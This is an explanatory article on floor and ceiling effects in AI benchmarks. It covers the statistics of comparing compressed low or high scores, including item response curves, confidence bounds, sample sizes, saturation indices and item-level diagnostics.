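# Floor and ceiling effects in AI benchmarks

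## What floor and ceiling effects are

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Each question or task is called an item, and the usual score is the share of items a model gets right. A floor effect occurs when scores bunch near the lowest value the test can register, which hides differences in ability below that point. A ceiling effect occurs when scores bunch near the highest value, which hides differences above that point. Both effects cause score compression, in which models of different ability receive nearly the same score.

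Both terms come from psychology and statistics. If preschool children take an intelligence test made for adults, many of them will score at or near the minimum, which is an IQ of about 40 on most such tests. A child who can do a few of the easier tasks may get the same score as a child who can do none, because the test has too few easy questions to distinguish them. A test made for young children, with easier questions, spreads the same group's scores out.

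*Floor and ceiling effects* (Haqiqatkhah, 2025) describes the two effects as a clustering of scores at the ends of a bounded scale, and separates causes in the instrument from causes in the thing it measures. A headache questionnaire whose lowest answer covers both "no headache" and "very slight headache" gives two different states the same score. A count of daily alcoholic drinks also piles up at zero, but those zeros are accurate because a person can't have fewer than zero drinks. The same distinction applies to benchmarks. If every model scores zero because none has any of the skill, the scores are correct and a finer test would not change them. The measurement problem arises when the models differ in skill but their scores don't show it.

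Statisticians treat such data as censored because a score at the floor gives only an upper limit on the test-taker's true level. Censoring also distorts summary statistics. In a normally distributed population with mean 0 and variance 1, recording everyone in the lowest fifth at the cut-off point raises the mean to about 0.11 and lowers the variance to about 0.69, so the group looks slightly better and much more uniform than it is.

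There is no agreed point at which bunched scores become a floor effect. *Modeling Floor Effects in Standardized Vocabulary Test Scores* notes this about language tests for preschool children. Clinical researchers often use the rule of thumb that a floor or ceiling effect is present if more than 15% of respondents get the minimum or maximum score. *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure* applies this rule to older patients with spinal fractures. The rule transfers poorly to AI benchmarks because ten models may all score between 1% and 4% without any of them scoring exactly zero.

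### Ability and score

Ability means how good a model is at whatever the items call for, such as algebra, reading charts or repairing code. Nobody observes it directly. A score is a count of right answers on one particular set of items, so it depends on the items as much as on the model. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines the expected score as the model's chance of success at each item's difficulty, averaged over all the items. If the items are replaced with harder ones, the same model's score falls.

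Luck further weakens the link between ability and score. In *Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models*, Harris (1989) simulated answers to 14 items from test-takers of known ability, on a scale where nearly everyone falls between −3 and +3. A test-taker with an ability of 0.64 got 6 items right, while one with an ability of −0.47 got 7.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) also makes this distinction for language models, between accuracy, which treats all items equally, and an estimate of ability, which accounts for each item's characteristics. Computing that estimate requires a precise definition of those characteristics.

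### The item response curve

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that give the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. The simplest of these models places ability and difficulty on one scale and uses only the distance between them:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success, p, is exactly one half. Plotting the formula against ability gives an S-shaped line called the item response curve. It is almost flat near 0 for test-takers far below the item's difficulty, climbs steeply around the difficulty, and flattens again near 1. The slope of the curve is p × (1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 where ability equals difficulty and falls to about 0.018 four units below that point. A small gain in ability there raises the score only about one fourteenth as much as the same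 gain at the peak.

Difficulty is the first of three commonly used parameters, and changing it shifts the whole curve left or right. The second is discrimination, which describes how well an item separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. It multiplies the distance inside the exponent, so a higher value makes the curve steeper. Harris points out that a steeper item separates people more sharply but over a narrower range of ability. Very steep items therefore put models far below their difficulty closer to the floor. A model two units below the difficulty succeeds 12% of the time when discrimination is 1, but only 2% of the time when it is 2.

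The third parameter covers guessing. On a multiple-choice item even a test-taker with no relevant ability is sometimes right, so the curve levels off at a guessing rate c and not at zero:

chance of success = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

With four equally plausible options c is about 0.25. The lower end of the curve rises to 25%, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty now succeeds 62.5% of the time. (Harris's version has an extra factor of 1.7 in the exponent, which changes the units of the scale and not the shape of the curve.)

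All of these formulas assume that answers depend on a single ability. Harris says real tests seldom, if ever, meet that assumption. It is a serious simplification for a benchmark that mixes skills such as reading a diagram and doing arithmetic on it. Researchers still apply the formulas to AI models. Sun and colleagues, for example, used the difficulty-only form to estimate item difficulties for 25 benchmarks.

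### Three models on an easy, a fitting and a hard test

Suppose three models are one unit of ability apart, and every item in a benchmark has the same difficulty. If that difficulty is 4, 3 and 2 units above the models' abilities, the formula gives scores of about 2%, 5% and 12%. If the difficulty instead equals the middle model's ability, the scores are about 27%, 50% and 73%.

| Test | Weakest model | Middle model | Strongest model | Spread |
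|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open answers, too hard | 2% | 5% | 12% | 10 points |
| Open answers, well matched | 27% | 50% | 73% | 46 points |
| Open answers, too easy | 88% | 95% | 98% | 10 points |
| Four options, too hard | 26% | 29% | 34% | 8 points |
| Four options, well matched | 45% | 63% | 80% | 35 points |

The models are the same in every row. On the too-hard test of 100 items, the two weaker models are about 3 correct answers apart, a gap that luck could easily produce or reverse, while on the matched test they are 23 apart. Results on the too-easy test exactly mirror those on the too-hard one. Guessing narrows the spread in both four-option rows because it raises the weaker models' scores most.

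The models still differ on the hard test. Each extra unit of ability still multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, and a long enough test would show the difference. But if the difficulty rises by another three units, the expected scores fall to 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.7%, so each model would average less than one right answer on 100 items.

Real benchmarks mix difficulties, so an overall score averages many such curves. The formal model in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) assumes that an item separates the leading models best when its difficulty is close to their capability, and hardly at all when it is far above or below. This assumption follows from the shape of the curve, and counts of benchmark items are consistent with it. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that 17.3% of 1,485 benchmark problems were solved by every model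 and 9.8% by none, so more than a quarter of the problems did nothing to separate the models.

A middling total score can hide a large floor of this kind. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a materials-science benchmark of 330 problems. The best general-purpose model scores 53.7%, but every general-purpose model tested failed the same 129 problems.

### Where the usable scale begins and ends

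The usable scale of a benchmark often starts above 0%, at chance level, which is the average score from random guessing. Chance level is near zero when a model must write its own answer, 25% when it chooses from four options, and 50% when it chooses from two. A score of 30% on a four-option test is therefore only 5 points into a usable range of 75, comparable to about 7% on a test with open answers.

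Chance level only approximates the success rate of weak models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted response curves to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. They first fixed the lower end of each curve at one half or one quarter, depending on the number of options, and then let it vary from item to item, because a tempting wrong option can pull models' success rate below chance.

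Their curves also have an adjustable upper end, which is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model matches the answer key. This probability is close to 1 for a sound item. If the key is wrong, a strong model loses the mark by answering correctly, so the upper end drops. Items with wrong keys lower the highest score a model can earn on the benchmark by answering correctly.

*TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, estimates this limit. A check found the labels 99.3% accurate where the two witnesses recorded for each label agreed, which was 62.3% of the test set, and 93.5% accurate where they disagreed. The weighted average is 97.1%, and a model that scored much higher would have to be reproducing the labellers' mistakes. This estimate is approximate because it is based on one listener's check of 197 clips. The best model scored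 86.13%, well below the estimated limit.

Other test sets have similar error rates. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate that label errors average at least 3.3% across ten widely used test sets, with 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. If 6% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model that scores 93% may have almost no room to improve its score.

### Lost in the scoring or lost in the data

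Some compression happens only when raw results are converted to reported scores, and rescoring can undo it. *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms* (Sansone, Schneider and colleagues, 2014) studied 311 people with autism or fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability. All had an IQ below 70 and at least one subtest score at the floor.

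In one worked case, a ten-year-old earns 10 raw points on a reasoning subtest. Children of that age average 24.31 points, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 3.37. The child is 4.25 standard deviations below average, but the published conversion stops at three, so the child gets the minimum score of 1. A score based on the child's actual distance from the average would be −2.75. Scores recalculated this way also tracked other measures of the participants' abilities better than the standard scores did, which is good evidence that the recovered differences were real.

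Rescoring cannot separate people who gave identical answers. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated a fixed test and raised the average ability of the people taking it until about a quarter of them answered everything correctly. Among the top fifth, the rank correlation between estimated and true ability fell from about 0.55 to 0.28. A purpose-built bounded scale did no better than the standard method, because everyone with a perfect score has the same pattern of answers. The same problem affects people who get every answer wrong. LOGIST, the estimation program that Harris describes, could not estimate ability for someone with a score of zero or a perfect score.

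### What compression can hide

Compression can hide four things: the order of the models, progress over time, different strengths behind equal totals, and faults in the test.

The loss of order is easiest to see at the top of a scale. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of one open-weight Qwen model, the official release and a version they had trained further on materials science. On MaScQA, an older test drawn from a graduate entrance examination, the two scored 94.8% and 94.9%. On FrontierMat they scored 36.7% and 55.4%. Part of that gap may reflect a different skill, since the extra training aimed at problems of the FrontierMat kind, but a reader of the older test alone would have called the two versions equal. (*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) uses "saturation" for top models that are statistically indistinguishable near the highest scores, and "stagnation" for the same condition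 without the high scores.)

A test can hide progress in a similar way. *Executive Function in Fragile X Syndrome* explains that, for people with the syndrome, a wide range of low raw scores converts to the single lowest standard score, so a patient can improve under treatment without any change in the reported score. Sun and colleagues prove a related result for benchmarks. Suppose a model improves only on items within a certain band of difficulty, and the benchmark has a gap in difficulty at least that wide between neighbouring items. In the worst case, no statistical test on that benchmark can detect the improvement, even with unlimited repeat runs.

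Equal totals can also hide differences in skill. Sansone and colleagues found that subtest scores at the floor made people's profiles look falsely flat, and that rescoring revealed their individual strengths and weaknesses. Totals well above the floor can mislead in the same way. On FrontierMat, Chen and colleagues report totals of 47.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 47.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But DeepSeek leads by 52.3% to 43.2% on the 88 problems about atoms and local structure, and Claude leads by 65.8% to 61.5% on the 130 problems that link several scales of structure. With so few problems in each group, luck may account for part of these gaps.

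Faults in the test are the hardest to notice, because a broken item and a very hard item can both produce nothing but zeros. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 programming tasks, required each task's author to run a strong model on it five times and investigate any result of 0% in case the grader was broken. Each author also had to write a reference solution that earned full marks. On 80 of the 100 tasks, none of the seven models tested earned full credit in all five runs, though the reference solutions show that full credit was possible on every one.

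## Checking whether differences between low scores are real

A score is an estimate from a limited number of items, so two equally able models will usually score slightly differently. Researchers often publish such differences without testing them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey, cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This omission matters most on a hard benchmark, where a model's whole score may come from three or four correct answers.

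### The uncertainty of one low score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible items. A model's true rate is the share of that whole pool it would get right. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the true rate, and for items marked right or wrong it is

standard error = √(score × (1 − score) / number of items)

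On 100 items, the standard error is 1.7 points for a score of 3%, 2.4 points for 6% and 5 points for 50%. The standard error of a low score is small in points but large relative to the score, and at 3% it is more than half the score.

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For 3 correct answers out of 100, that gives −0.3% to 6.3%, but a success rate can't be negative. The interval assumes errors are equally likely in both directions, which is false near zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several kinds of interval on 80,000 simulated datasets of 3 to 100 items. On the small datasets, only Wilson intervals and Bayesian credible intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should. A Wilson interval contains every true rate compatible with the observed count. It is 1.0% to 8.5% for 3 correct out of 100 and 2.8% to 12.5%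 for 6 correct, so the two ranges overlap heavily.

### What a score of zero allows

For a score of zero the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model were certain to fail every item in the pool. A direct calculation is more useful. If the true rate is p, the chance of failing 100 independent items in a row is (1 − p)^100. That chance is 37% for a true rate of 1%, 13% for 2% and just under 5% for 3%. By the usual 5% standard, a model with no successes in 100 items may therefore have a true rate of up to about 3%. (A two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end, reaches 3.6%.)

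When a model fails every item, dividing 3 by the number of items gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on its true success rate. The bound is nearly 10% for 30 items and 0.6% for 500. The items must be independent, so five failed runs on the same 100 items do not count as 500 items. The bound also assumes that the answers were marked correctly.

### The gap between two scores

If two models' results are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For scores of 3% and 6% on 100 items, it is 2.9 points. The 3-point gap is therefore about one standard error, below the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. Two equally able models would differ by at least that much roughly 30% of the time.

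*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which looks for biases that language models fail to mention, uses the Agresti–Caffo interval for differences between proportions. This method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group, which makes the interval more reliable for small samples and extreme proportions. For 6 against 3 correct answers, the interval runs from −3.2 to +9.1 points, so the data are compatible with either a clear lead for the higher-scoring model or a small lead for the other one.

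The same reasoning shows how many items a benchmark would need. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a gap that really exists, and 80% is the customary target. For two independent samples,

items per model = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the two constants for a 5% significance level and 80% power. With true rates of 3% and 6% the answer is about 745 items per model.

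Scores of 3% and 6% are 0.72 units apart on the ability scale of the item response curve. Two models with the same gap in ability, centred on 50%, would score 41% and 59%, and 118 items would be enough to separate them. The gap in points is six times as large in the middle of the curve, while its standard error is only about 2.4 times as large. A benchmark hard enough to produce scores of 3% and 6% therefore needs more than six times as many items to detect the same difference in ability.

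### Comparing answers on the same items

Models on a leaderboard normally answer the same items, so comparing them item by item gives a more precise result. The analyst subtracts one model's mark from the other's on each item. Items that both models solve or both fail contribute nothing to the difference. The analyst can then use McNemar's test to check whether the discordant items, which one model solves and the other fails, favour one model more than chance would explain.

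Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the gain from pairing on 40 pairs of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. Miller's formula for unpaired samples required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired method. The ratio ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 and was largest where the two models succeeded on the same items.

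In the example of 3% and 6%, the number of items needed falls from 745 to about 254 in the best case, where the stronger model solves everything the weaker one solves. Even then, 100 items are too few. Only three items would be solved by one model and not the other, all favouring the stronger model, and luck would put all three on the same side a quarter of the time, as with three coin tosses. If the two models solve entirely different items, the split is six to three, and luck produces a split at least that uneven about half the time.

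If two models differ on five items and the same model answers all five correctly, the p-value is 0.0625. With six such items, it is 0.031. The difference between a model with no correct answers and one with five or fewer is therefore not significant at the 0.05 level, however many items the benchmark has.

Questions that share material weaken the evidence further. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and Miller found that accounting for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each translated into several languages, the factor was 1.88. The same adjustment applies to a multimodal benchmark with several questions about each image. If a model's three correct answers all concern one image, the evidence they provide is closer to that of one independent success than three.

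### Repeating the run

A language model may answer the same item correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of items. Averaging several runs reduces only prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference between two typical models is about 11 points for an unpaired comparison, 8 points for a paired one, and 2 to 4 points when the analyst also averages over runs.

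Miller calculates how quickly the benefit of extra runs shrinks. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items, two runs cut the variance of the score by a third compared with a single run, and four runs cut it by half. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many runs are used.

For very low scores, the benefit of repeating a run depends on how the successes arise. If a model scores 3% because it has a 3% chance of solving each item, all the uncertainty is prediction noise, and eight runs on 100 items give as precise an estimate as one run on 800. If the model instead always solves the same three items and always fails the other 97, repeating the run does not make the estimate more precise. One run cannot distinguish these cases, but a second usually can, because the model will rarely solve any item twice in the first case and will solve the same three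 both times in the second.

The safe procedure, which handles both cases, is to average each item's marks over the runs and compute the standard error from those averages. This average is different from pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds. Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. At temperature zero, a model gives its most probable output every time, so a model with a 3% chance of getting each item right could score zero.

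Enough repeated runs can also show which model does better on this particular benchmark. Kotawala points out that if only these items matter, there is no wider pool to generalise to, so the choice of items adds no uncertainty. The runs would still not show which model would do better on another set of equally hard items.

### The smallest gap a benchmark can detect

The sample-size formula can also be solved for the gap. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a benchmark of a given size has an 80% chance of detecting:

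minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × (standard deviation of the item-by-item differences) / √(number of items)

*MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical benchmarks, reports this figure for each benchmark, averaged over pairs of its nine models. The average is 0.008 on PatientInstruct and 0.087 on N2C2, so a gap of 0.03 between two models would be convincing on PatientInstruct but uninformative on N2C2.

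Kotawala expresses the same idea as a resolution ratio, which is the number of items in a benchmark divided by the number needed to detect the observed gap. A ratio below 1 means the benchmark is too small for a gap of that size. For scores of 3% and 6% on 100 items, the ratio is 0.13. Even on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject examination with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten had ratios below 1. The number rose to six when Kotawala treated the 14 subjects as clusters.

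This standard is stricter than ordinary statistical significance. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, two models 0.46 points apart had a p-value of 0.049 but a ratio of only about one half. The ratio is also easy to miscalculate. Three of the five formulas and tools Kotawala checked give half the required number of items if the user multiplies their result for unpaired samples by one minus the correlation.

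Near the floor, the minimum detectable difference between two models is smaller in percentage points but larger on the ability scale. If one model's true rate is 3%, a second model needs a true rate of about 14% to be reliably distinguishable on 100 items, treating the samples as independent. That gap is 11 points, or 1.6 units on the ability scale. Around 50%, the corresponding gap is 19 points, or 0.8 units. The smaller gap in points near the floor therefore doesn't show that a hard benchmark is more precise.

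When a language model judges the answers, part of the uncertainty comes from different judges favouring different systems, and adding items does not reduce it. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgments on a scale from 0 to 5. With one judge, the minimum detectable difference was between 0.58 and 1.24 points for 30 items, and would still be between 0.40 and 1.09 points with unlimited items. Anand's formula uses 1.96 and leaves out the allowance for 80% power, so these figures would be higher by the definition above. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points.

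Anand prefers the minimum detectable difference to reliability coefficients, which divide the variance between systems by the total variance, because the variance between systems is hard to estimate from a few dozen systems. Its uncertainty was more than 100% of the estimate, compared with about 7% for the minimum detectable difference. The argument is stronger when scores are bunched together, since the variance between systems is then close to zero.

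### An index for a whole leaderboard

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* extends this reasoning from a pair of models to the top of a leaderboard. The study measures compression with a single index, calculated from the scores of the first and fifth models:

R = (top score − fifth score) / (standard error of the difference)

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. Values from 0.7 to 0.9 count as high saturation and values of 0.9 or more as very high. The standard error comes from the formula for independent samples, except that the square root of the number of items replaces the number itself. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand items, and the square root keeps the largest from dominating the results.

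If the top model scores 6% and the fifth 3% on 100 items, the effective sample size is 10, the standard error of the difference is 9.2 points, R is 0.32 and the index is 0.90, on the border of the highest band. The index is almost the same, 0.92, for MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark whose top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%. In the study's terms, the first benchmark is stagnated and MATH-500 is saturated, because only MATH-500 has scores near the maximum. The index does not distinguish the two cases because its formula takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so a reader also has to look at the raw scores.

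The square root has a large effect on the verdict, as recalculating the index with the full number of items shows.

| Case | Items | Index with square root | Index with all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 6%, fifth 3% | 100 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Top 6%, fifth 3% | 745 | 0.75 | below 0.001 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |

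In the second row, which has 745 items, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 3% and 6%, yet the published formula still puts the benchmark in the high band. Some reduction in sample size is reasonable because related items carry less information than independent ones, but taking the square root reduces it much more than the clustering Miller measured would. Adjusted for shared passages, DROP's 9,622 questions are equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones, while the square root of 9,622 is 98.

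Using the full number of items does not fix the index, because the index compares the best of five scores with the worst. Luck alone would typically spread five equally able models with independent errors over about 1.6 standard errors of the difference. An R of that size gives an index of 0.07, which is in the low band. On 100 items with a true rate of 4.5%, that spread is nearly 5 points. The 3-point range in the example is smaller than that, so it is no evidence that the five models differ, even though the recalculated index of 0.35 is only moderate.

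The study applied its index to 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29, including 14 in the very high band. These counts depend on the choice of formula. When the formula used the full number of items, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same band. The ranking is therefore better supported than the count of 29.

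Of the design properties also examined in the study, age and number of items were most consistently associated with saturation. The saturated share rose from 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Part of the association with number of items follows from the index's formula, because more items reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for any given gap.

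Several features meant to prevent saturation made no reliable difference. Benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, though the comparison is weak because it included only four private benchmarks. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones, and those with varied wording did not differ significantly from those built on templates. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months old compared with 49. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age.

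### Other measures of how well a benchmark separates models

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, propose a discriminability score that needs only the models' scores:

discriminability = (standard deviation / mean) × √(share of pairs more than 2 points apart)

They consider values above 0.4 good and values below 0.2 minimal. Across 11 models, the value is 0.74 for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 0.16 for MATH-500.

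The formula doesn't account for the number of items. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points, and any difference between two models exceeds the 2-point threshold. Dividing by the mean also favours hard benchmarks. Scores on IFBench, which tests instruction following, range from 11% to 32%, and its discriminability is 0.31. Scores on MATH-500 have nearly twice the range, from 49% to 87%, but its discriminability is about half as high.

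*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rates 158 benchmarks using scores from the technical reports of 117 models. The index combines discrimination, remaining headroom and adoption by capable models, with roughly equal weights. Discrimination has two parts. One is the range covered by the middle 80% of scores, divided by a fixed 100 points, which avoids the problem with the mean. The other is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range. That threshold shrinks as the range narrows. If scores range from 1% to 7%, the threshold is 0.12 points, so any difference between two scores on a 100-item benchmark exceeds it.

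Suppose five models score 1%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 7% on 100 items, and another five score 47%, 48%, 50%, 52% and 53%. The gaps in points are the same in both sets. Under a chi-squared test that treats the samples as independent, both sets are consistent with five equally able models (p = 0.15 for the low scores and 0.90 for the middle scores).

| Measure | Scores from 1% to 7% | Scores from 47% to 53% |
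|---|---|---|
| Saturation index | 0.62 (moderate) | 0.93 (very high) |
| Discriminability score | 0.44 (good) | 0.04 (minimal) |
| Discrimination in the Benchmark Health Index | about 0.49 | about 0.49 |
| Largest gap | 6 points | 6 points |
| Minimum detectable difference | 7.8 points | 19.8 points |

The discriminability score is more than twelve times higher near the floor. This is partly justified, because the step from 1% to 7% represents a larger difference in ability than the step from 47% to 53%. But luck alone produces a large spread relative to the mean when the mean is very low. Among equally able models on 100 items, the standard deviation from luck is about 10% of the mean when the true rate is 50%, and 49% when it is 4%. A score above 0.4 is therefore weak evidence that a small, very hard benchmark can tell models apart.

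The Benchmark Health Index can also give high ratings to benchmarks with floored scores. The 0.49 in the table, estimated from the weights implied by the published ratings, exceeds MMLU-Pro's 0.46. Headroom would be about 0.96 because the scores are low. Together these values would bring the overall index to about 0.50 even with no credit for adoption, slightly above AIME 2025, which ranks 16th of the 158. Zhu and colleagues note that scores clustered near the floor can combine substantial headroom with limited discrimination, but a weighted sum allows high headroom to offset low discrimination.

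Only the minimum detectable difference takes full account of the number of items, and in both columns it exceeds the largest gap. It fails when every model scores zero, because the item-by-item differences then have no variance and the formula gives zero, which would mean perfect precision. In that case, the figure to report is the bound of 3 divided by the number of items.

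## Examining results question by question

A total score shows how many items a model solved but not which ones, so two benchmarks with the same low average can have different problems. To see the difference, an analyst needs a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for right or wrong.

Often only a benchmark's builders have its results for each question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits one statistical model to many benchmarks, uses average scores because question-level results are unavailable for many of them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing these results, partly so that outsiders can check whether individual questions work as intended.

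### How many models solve each item

The simplest summary of the table is a histogram. The analyst counts how many models solved each item, then plots the number of items at each count, from zero to the total number of models.

Suppose ten models take a benchmark of 100 open-answer items and average 10%. Very different histograms are compatible with that average.

| Pattern | Items no model solves | Items some models solve | Items all ten solve | Models' scores |
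|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model solves the same ten items | 90 | 0 | 10 | all 10% |
| Each model solves ten items that no other model solves | 0 | 100 | 0 | all 10% |
| Every model has a 10% chance on every item | about 35 | about 65 | 0 | about 5% to 15% |
| Each model solves all that the next weaker one solves, plus two more | 81 | 18 | 1 | 1% to 19% |

If every model solves the same ten items on a 100-item benchmark, ten items are too easy for this group and 90 are too hard. The benchmark needs items of intermediate difficulty; more runs or more items of the same two kinds would not help. If the models solve different items, the benchmark detects differences between them, but those differences don't appear in the total scores.

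Differences in how many models answer each item correctly may be luck. If ten models each had a 10% chance on every one of 100 items, about 35 items would have no successes, 39 would have one, 19 two, 6 three and 1 four or more. A real histogram with many more items at zero and at the high counts shows that the items differ in difficulty. A second run also helps separate luck from difficulty, as it does for a single model.

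Guessing shifts the histogram of how many models answer each item correctly. If 12 models guess at random on four-option items, the counts centre on three, and all 12 miss the same item only about 3% of the time. If all 12 miss many more items than that, they are probably choosing the same option that is marked wrong, either because it is tempting or because the answer key is wrong.

### Counting the pairs an item separates

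If k of m models solve an item, the item separates k(m − k) pairs of models, because each model that succeeded differs from each model that failed. Ten models form 45 pairs. An item that five models solve separates 25 pairs, an item that one solves separates 9, and an item that all or none solve separates no pairs. An item is discordant, in the paired comparison described earlier, for each pair it separates, so adding up k(m − k) over the benchmark gives the total number of discordant items across all pairs.

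In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) made this count for 12 models (66 pairs) on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation.

| Models that solved the item | Items | Share of items | Pairs separated per item | Share of all separations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 12 | 148 | 36.5% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 or 11 | 72 | 17.7% | 11 | about 13% |
| 2, 3 or 10 | 52 | 12.8% | 20 to 27 | about 18% |
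| 4 to 9 | 134 | 33.0% | 27 to 36 | 68.9% |

A third of the items therefore supply more than two thirds of the separating evidence. The average item separates 22.9% of the pairs, so an average pair of models disagrees on about 93 of the 406 items. This benchmark is nearer its ceiling than its floor. The models scored between 75% and 90%, and all 12 solved 143 of the 148 items that separate no pairs, while none solved the other 5. On a benchmark near its floor, most such items would be ones that no model solved, and the formula would work the same way.

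When 12 models are tested, an item that 11 of them pass is still informative because it separates the one that failed from the rest. An item that only one model passes is informative in the same way, and on a very hard benchmark such items may supply most of the evidence. A single success may be luck, so these are the first items to run again.

A benchmark author's difficulty labels are a poor substitute for these counts. Pall's questions are labelled easy, medium or hard according to the number of reasoning steps, but accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the 12 models.

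Pair counts can also mislead, because they ignore which model succeeded. In the ten-model example, there are 900 separations when each model solves different items, although all the models tie. If each model instead solves everything the next weaker one solves plus some more items, there are only 330 separations, yet all ten models can be ranked.

### Whether the stronger models succeed

The point-biserial correlation measures whether the models that solve an item are also the ones with high totals. It is the ordinary correlation between the item's marks (1 or 0) and the models' total scores:

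r = (mean total of models that solved the item − mean total of models that failed it) / (standard deviation of the totals) × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of models that solved the item. Take the ten models that score 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, whose standard deviation is 5.74. If the best three solve an item, the two means are 17 and 7 and the correlation is 0.80. If the weakest three solve it and the others fail, the correlation is −0.80. If only the best model solves it, the correlation is 0.52, the highest value that an item with one success can reach in this group.

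A negative correlation between the score on a question and the total score often indicates a fault in the question or its grading. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) derives this from the assumption that a model's total score captures everything its answers reveal about its ability. If so, the chance of answering each question correctly must rise with ability, which makes every question's correlation with the total positive. A negative correlation may come from a wrong answer key, ambiguous wording or a grader that rejects correct answers.

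Truong and colleagues used this correlation and two related statistics to flag items in nine benchmarks, and experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the flagged items. They also tested a language model as a first reviewer to reduce the experts' work. Such faults can greatly affect rankings near the top of a scale. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from last to second after the invalid questions were revised. However, a negative correlation doesn't prove that an item is faulty, because the item may test a different skill from the rest of the benchmark.

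The statistic is less reliable when totals are very low, because the item is itself part of the total. If one model solves one item and every other model scores zero, that item's correlation is exactly 1, even though it is based on a single right answer. Leaving the item out of the total removes the overlap, but in this example every remaining total is zero, so the correlation is undefined. It is always undefined for an item that no model solves. The statistic is also less reliable when there are few models. For an item unrelated to ability, chance alone produces correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.33 among ten models and 0.20 among 27.

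In *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026) used point-biserial correlations to build DatBench, a collection of items from 33 datasets for vision-language models, which take images and text as input. They cleaned the datasets, ran 27 models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, and kept the items with the highest correlations. On document-reading tasks, 40% of the items supplied about 90% of the sum of all the correlations. The last items added had negative correlations, so the sum peaked before all the items were included.

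The models' scores were much further apart on the selected items. In the general question-answering group, the gap between InternVL2-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct grew from 15 points to 51.

| Version of the general group | InternVL2-2B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original datasets | 63.5% | 78.9% | 15.4 points |
| After cleaning | 41.7% | 59.8% | 18.1 points |
| After cleaning and selection | 12.7% | 63.7% | 51.0 points |

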